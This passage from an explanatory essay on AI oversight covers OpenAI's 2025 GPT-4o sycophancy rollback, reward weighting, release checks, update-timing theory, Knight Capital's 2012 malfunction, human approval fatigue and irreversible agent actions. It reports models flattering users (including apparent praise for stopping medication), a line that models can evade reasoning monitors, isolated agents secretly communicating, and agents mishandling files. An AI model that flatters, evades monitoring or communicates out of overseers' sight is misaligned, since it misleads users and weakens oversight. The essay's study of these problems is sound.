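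This policy protects the evidence only from direct pressure. thezvi suggests that indirect pressure may also be making models' reasoning harder to monitor. Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default. When the model has a reason to evade monitoring, it often can, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

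## A reward change that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly to make better use of user feedback. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call such flattery and ready agreement sycophancy. OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, then more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

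### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. That Friday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with a user who complained that the model had become a yes-man, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). More examples appeared over the weekend, including one in which ChatGPT put a user's IQ at 130 to 145 after they asked about it in deliberately garbled spelling. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a more worrying screenshot, in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication.

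*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), free users got the previous version first, and everyone had it by late Tuesday 29 April.

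### How the reward changed

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. How the finished model behaves depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measures or how the weights changed.

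A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can together favour flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval gets 12% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.64. If three separate changes each move 12% of the weight to approval, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. Training favours flattery once approval has more than a third of the weight. Testing each change separately would miss this, because the candid answer still scores higher under any one of them.

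The new reward was in one sense more complete than the old one, because it added user approval, which a chatbot's designers should care about. But Cross and colleagues proved that a proxy that includes everything people care about can still do harm if its weights are wrong.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Ratings from users are cheap and plentiful, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of chatbots already in public use, explains why its developers stopped treating predicted thumbs-ups as a direct training reward. In a small study, these predictions had agreed closely with the developers' main reward model about which chatbots were better. But the developers found several biases that a chatbot could exploit:

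- Users often rate the final answer but not the clarifying question that made it possible, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
- Many ratings come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictions favour flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of ratings from others, such as image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings from the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
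- A user who was already pleased may reward a mediocre reply.

After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking answers that the chatbot had already written.

Other developers have used user reactions directly, but alongside separate safeguards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "Love" reactions that people can give to Meta AI's replies, combined with a safety reward model and a helpfulness reward model trained on experts' comparisons. A reply without a reaction counts as zero, whether the user disliked it or just didn't react.

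People may also sincerely prefer an answer that is bad for them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who used a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They were also more likely to say they would use the AI again, which a company that counts returning users would record as a success.

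### Four checks before release

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. The table draws on the company's second account of the update and on Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked with a team at The New York Times to interview more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed datasets | Generally good, including on behaviour | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
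| Safety evaluations | Among the best of many candidate versions | Looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | Didn't track sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Relied on judgment and couldn't block a release |

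The most useful warning came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts may be true if staff discussed the problem without recording it as a test result, and in both, people inside the company had noticed that something was wrong.

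OpenAI released the update anyway, giving more weight to measurements showing that real users liked it than to the impressions of a few experts. It had no test to settle the disagreement because its release process didn't evaluate sycophancy, even though its own rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

The A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed. They measured thumbs-ups, choices between pairs of answers, and how often people used ChatGPT. The new reward also included thumbs-ups, so the tests partly measured what the model had learned to produce. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the reward and the tests. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by checking their chatbot with a reward model trained on separate data, but separate data doesn't help if all the raters like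 flattery.

Comparing single answers has another weakness. A commentator quoted by Fortune at the time suggested that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that users hate constant flattery.

### Five days or nineteen weeks

The correction took five days from the start of the release. That is quick for a large company, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had moved them to the new model in two days. The A/B test exposed far fewer people, so the mistake would have done much less harm if OpenAI had discovered it then.

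The delay looks longer if the problem began before April. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as sycophantic too. Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* dates the March update to the 27th and reports complaints on Reddit that GPT-4o was too eager to please. OpenAI did not restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Reversing an update that combines many changes can remove several useful changes along with the harmful one.

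OpenAI released GPT-5, a less sycophantic default model, on 7 August, 19 weeks after the March update. By then, some of the damage may have been irreversible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases don't show that the chatbot caused the crises, and many have no clear connection to the April update.

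OpenAI learned of such cases slowly because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. A rise in daily use was also not good evidence that users were doing well. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

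More frequent revision would probably not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and one of them made the flattery worse. If it had retrained the model every week on the same ratings, weighted the same way, it would have kept rewarding flattery. The useful correction came from people who complained publicly about the chatbot as a whole, which the buttons under individual answers did not let them do.

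### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

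Changing the system prompt was a quick stopgap, but it affects a model's answers less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore revised the reward again, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a training signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed conversations (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
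| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early tests with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI trained the model to avoid sycophancy and then measured the result using its own definition of sycophancy. If training and testing used similar graders, a model could improve its score partly by flattering people in ways the graders missed.

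Two independent studies also suggest progress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites both in its summary of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Researchers including some from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both studies examined harms related to flattery more than flattery itself.

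Subtler agreement is harder to rule out, and some users suspect that ChatGPT still flatters them in less noticeable ways. In an informal test for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it partly agreed. When the journalist claimed the opposite in a new conversation, ChatGPT replied "Broadly, yes." Both answers included qualifications, and one pair of conversations proves little.

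These results measure the models, so they don't show whether the new release rules would let a few uneasy experts stop an update that users liked. The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. A memo linked to that message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints and didn't remove it from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, according to Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026).

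### When it is safer to wait

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's game, people have no reason to hold back a revision, because a human who sees everything and chooses correctly never makes things worse. When revisions can do harm, making fewer of them may be better. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, work out how long to wait between these risky revisions.

Their subject is updates to a policy (a rule for making decisions), not to a reward. Suppose a hospital uses a policy to decide which patients should receive a drug. It trains a candidate policy each period as more data arrive, but chance variation in the data can make a candidate worse than the policy in use. The hospital must fix its schedule of replacements in advance. It wants the highest average performance over T periods, with at most b harmful replacements expected in total.

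Zhou and colleagues assume that candidates get better on average. They prove that the hospital should then always install the newest candidate whenever it makes a change, so it only has to choose the dates. If it waits h periods, the expected improvement grows in proportion to h, but the random variation grows only with √h. The chance that a replacement does harm is

Φ(−(μ/σ)·√h),

where μ is the average improvement per period, σ is the size of the random variation, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If μ/σ is 0.5, the chance of harm is 31% after one period, 16% after four and 2.3% after 16.

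Theorem 1 gives the best interval when T is large:

h = (2σ²/μ²) · [L − (3/2)·log L + a bounded correction], where L = log(T/b).

Because of the first factor, people should update often when improvement is fast and steady, and wait longer when it is slow or noisy. Halving μ/σ eventually makes the best wait about four times as long. The second factor grows only logarithmically as the harm budget b shrinks, because the chance of harm falls roughly exponentially with the wait.

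The table applies the underlying limit on harm to 1,000 periods with steady learning. It shows the shortest equal interval that stays within each budget.

| Expected harmful updates allowed (b) | Wait if μ/σ is 0.5 | Wait if μ/σ is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 periods | 46 periods |
| 0.1 | 31 periods | 90 periods |
| 0.01 | 45 periods | 143 periods |

In the first column of waits, each tenfold increase in the schedule's safety lengthens the wait by only 13 or 14 periods. When learning is noisier, the same safety requires much longer waits.

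When the pace of learning changes, the best schedule spaces updates unevenly. Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulations and on records from a large trial of stroke treatments, where the policy chose which patients should get aspirin. Their schedules did at least as well as the alternatives at every budget. In the simulation with the clearest improvements and a budget of 0.01, their schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating in every period, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. Most of its updates came in the first half, while learning was fastest. When learning was very noisy, the budget sometimes didn't allow even one update.

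### Why waiting would not have caught the flattery

The theorem covers chance errors, which average out as data accumulate, whereas OpenAI's error was a bias. Its A/B tests accurately measured approval, which was the wrong thing to measure, so a longer test of the same kind would only have made the company more confident. If training lowers true utility by half of σ per period, the same formula gives a 69% chance of harm after one period and 98% after 16. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that candidates improve on average.

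The method also requires past records that show which updates did harm. Records based on thumbs-ups and daily use would have listed the April update as a success. The budget counts all harmful updates equally, so one that makes the tone slightly worse uses up as much of it as one that encourages people to stop taking their medication. Zhou and colleagues name this as a limitation.

The result is also hard to apply to rewards because its model assumes that the old policy keeps performing equally well while people wait, so they lose only the improvement they could have had. An agent optimising a flawed proxy may do more harm every day. For example, the slow recommender could use up its safe distance in 57 hours. If people needed two weeks of feedback to tell whether a new reward was better, no interval between revisions would be both short enough to keep the agent safe and long enough to gather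 the evidence. They would have to slow the agent down, stop it while they waited, or find clearer feedback.

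## When the agent acts faster than people can respond

OpenAI took five days to withdraw its flattering model, but some automated systems can do lasting damage in less than an hour. On 1 August 2012, a trading system at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

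### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight's system took customers' orders to buy or sell shares, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the stock exchanges. It needed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. An old piece of code called Power Peg could no longer do this. Knight had stopped using it in 2003, moved its share-counting function elsewhere in 2005, and never retested Power Peg.

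In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the signal switched on Power Peg on the eighth, which started sending child orders without stopping.

In 45 minutes, the system sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is about 1,500 trades a second, or nearly 19,000 for each parent order. The eventual loss works out to about $10 million for each of those minutes.

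Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to act on the warning, twice as long as the malfunction lasted. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. At a steady rate, these positions would have passed $2 million in under a second, so only an automatic control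 could have enforced the limit in time.

While trying to find the fault, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Unlike a repair, disconnecting the system would not have required a correct diagnosis.

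The router's behaviour came from a software error rather than an incomplete reward, so the case is not evidence of overoptimisation. But it does show how long people can take to correct a machine even when it doesn't resist. An agent with a flawed reward could be harder to catch, because its results may look good on the measure people are watching.

A federal rule already required brokers to have controls that blocked orders above preset limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

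### How long AI agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or its user interrupts it. The median such turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, about as long as Knight's malfunction. That threshold then fell somewhat.

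The user may be watching during a long turn, so it isn't necessarily unsupervised. A turn's length also doesn't show how much the agent did. Anthropic had released a mode in which one model generated text 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn could produce as much text as nearly two hours at normal speed.

People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

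That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). More interruptions therefore don't show that users were catching more dangerous actions.

The study covered millions of interactions, including 500,000 interruptions and a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. In that sample, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These are upper estimates, because Claude classified the data and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The study covers only one company's models, and nearly half the actions in the sample were for software engineering.

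### When approval becomes a habit

Asking people to approve each action gives them frequent chances to correct the agent, but this makes the update interval very short only if people use those chances, and they often don't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the company also tested whether people would notice an unsafe one.

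Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing manual approval with the automated check.

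Other studies found similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so it can't show how common these habits are among developers in general.

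*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so a general decline in standards probably doesn't explain the change. The agents' code may have improved, though the size of their submissions hardly changed.

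Missed faults lengthen the real interval between corrections. If a fault stays visible and each check has the same chance, p, of revealing it, people need 1/p checks on average to notice it. If they check every 30 minutes, that takes almost three hours on average when p is 17% and ten hours when p is 5%. If their attention drops and p falls from 17% to 5%, they must check 3.4 times as often to find faults as quickly as before.

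More requests for review can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second nominally has more oversight, but its reviewer may end up approving everything. The paper argues that designers should treat human attention as limited and reserve it for the actions where it matters most.

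### Many slow agents can make a fast one

An agent that becomes ten times as fast needs revisions ten times as often, because the distance it moves between revisions must stay within the safe distance. In its starting state, the recommender can go about 57 hours without a revision at 0.1 units an hour, but only 34 minutes at 10 units an hour.

A hundred agents that each move 0.1 units an hour can together move as fast as one agent that moves 10 units an hour. If they all push the same feed in the same direction, they use up the safe distance in 34 minutes, even though each moves it less than 0.06 units. Someone who reviewed each agent's work separately would see only a tiny change.

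Agents with the same proxy are likely to push the feed in similar directions, and a guarantee has to hold in the worst case, where a hundred agents move it a hundred times as far as one. If they pushed in unrelated directions, their effects would partly cancel out. A hundred agents would typically move the feed only about ten times as far as one, and would take nearly six hours to cover the safe distance.

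Running several agents at once is already common at OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an account of the company's usage data, reports that 28.6% of its workers regularly oversee five or more agents at once, and only 10.7% run one at a time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the top 1% of users on its staff regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That would mean seven or eight agents running throughout an eight-hour working day. If the agents work on separate projects, their speeds don't add up in the same way, but one person still has to divide their attention among them.

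People can also be slow to notice what a large group of agents is doing. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began communicating with each other on 8 July 2026. The alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

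### How many people 60 agents need

Suppose a company runs 60 coding agents on separate projects, and each can safely work for 30 minutes between checks. A check takes one person five minutes, and the agent waits during it. The staff do nothing but check agents, and they never miss a fault. Each agent needs five minutes of someone's time in every 35, so one person can supervise seven agents.

Suppose the agents become ten times as fast. They reach the same safe distance in three minutes, but a check still takes five minutes because people have just as much work to read.

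| | Original agents | Agents ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Work between checks | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Length of each check | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of time spent working | 86% | 38% |
| Agents per supervisor | 7 | 1.6 |
| Supervisors for 60 agents | 9 | 38 |
| Total work done | 1 | 4.4 |

The faster agents do 4.4 times as much work, but they need about four times as many supervisors. If the company kept its original nine, the agents would spend nearly all their time waiting and produce only about 5% more than before.

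Hiring more people works only because the agents pause during checks. If a fast agent kept going, it would pass its safe distance before anyone had finished reading what it had just done.

The assumption that nobody misses a fault also matters. If supervisors caught faults as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 16 of them would have to check each piece of work to match the automated check's 89%, and more if they tended to miss the same faults. Automated checks can keep pace with the agents, but somebody has to check their work too, as with the language model that revised the counsellor's reward.

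### Damage that a revision can't undo

A revision can limit only the harm that comes after it. Revisions can therefore guarantee an acceptable loss only if people could accept the worst thing the agent could do before the next one. If a single command can delete the only copy of a company's records, checking the agent every minute guarantees no more than checking it every day, so a person or an automated safeguard has to stop the command before it runs.

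Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and other investors had already traded at prices that Knight's orders had moved.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions between checks has about a 55% chance of taking at least one, if irreversible actions occur at random. Most would be harmless, since the category includes sending an ordinary email to a customer, but people who check later can't undo the harmful ones.

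People also need to learn what is dangerous before the agent does it. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies when this is possible. It considers a controller that doesn't know how its machine behaves rather than a human who is unsure what to reward, but the timing problem is similar. The controller must be safe under every possibility it hasn't ruled out. Saligrama defines commitment as the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if one of those possibilities were true. The controller can't use evidence from that action to justify taking it, because the evidence arrives afterward.

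One of Saligrama's examples is a machine that may be healthy or worn. The numbers here are illustrative. In each of 1,000 rounds, the controller chooses a power setting, u, between 0 and 1 and earns u points. A healthy machine never overheats. A worn one heats up by u² each round and fails if its total heating exceeds 4. After each round, the controller gets a reading that averages 0 if the machine is healthy and u if it is worn, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

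A controller that knew the machine was healthy would run it at full power and earn 1,000 points. One that had to protect a worn machine could earn at most about 63 points, by running it at very low power the whole time.

Testing the machine before turning up the power uses up the heat that a worn machine can tolerate, because the evidence from each round is also proportional to u². However the controller divides its tests, the KL divergence between the readings it would expect from a healthy machine and a worn one can't exceed 2 before it commits. That isn't enough if it may risk destroying a worn machine only one time in a million. Saligrama's theorem implies that, even when the machine is healthy, the controller must stay within the worn machine's limit at least 82% of the time. On average, it gives up at least about 770 of the 1,000 points.

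More time doesn't help, because the total evidence available before commitment stays the same. More frequent readings would help only if they provided new information without heating the machine, as a separate temperature sensor might.

Saligrama also gives a case in which the controller can learn safely. A car drives towards a wall, brakes fully, and returns to its starting point for another run. The controller isn't told how strong the brakes are, so it starts slowly and measures how quickly the car loses speed. Each run is safe and provides evidence about the brakes, so the controller can gradually approach the highest safe speed. Over T runs, its total loss compared with a controller given the brakes' strength in advance grows only in proportion to √(T log T), so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero.

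When the agent's early steps are small, reversible and informative, people who revise its reward are in a similar position to the driver. They are closer to the controller with the worn machine if the first clear sign of a bad reward is the damage it causes. They must then either accept some risk or keep the agent within limits that would be safe even if the reward were wrong.

### What slower agents cost

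Slowing an agent down gives people more time to respond, but it also delays the benefits. For the recommender, the loss from this delay can be small. In the worst case, the slow agent reaches peak utility after 30 hours and the fast one after 18 minutes. If people stop either agent at the peak and the improvement lasts, the slow agent loses only about 0.1% of the first year's gain.

Waiting for a person is a much bigger drawback when the agent's output depends on its speed. Anthropic reports that business customers who used its automated check instead of manual approval submitted about 25% more code changes, though other differences between the customers may explain part of the gap. An agent that defends a network against a fast attack could be almost useless if it had to wait for a person.

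Designers can limit the slowdown by delaying only the actions that people can't undo. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, a person would have to review eight a day. The reviewer could give each one proper attention, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* recommends.

Identifying those eight is difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run an installation script can look routine even though the script may contain any instructions. In 80 reports, some of them among those 31, users had let the agent act without asking.

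Designers can also make more actions reversible. They could keep deleted records for a month, hold outgoing emails for an hour, or have the agent work on a copy of the files. The agent could then continue at full speed while people still had time to step in. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or reverse.
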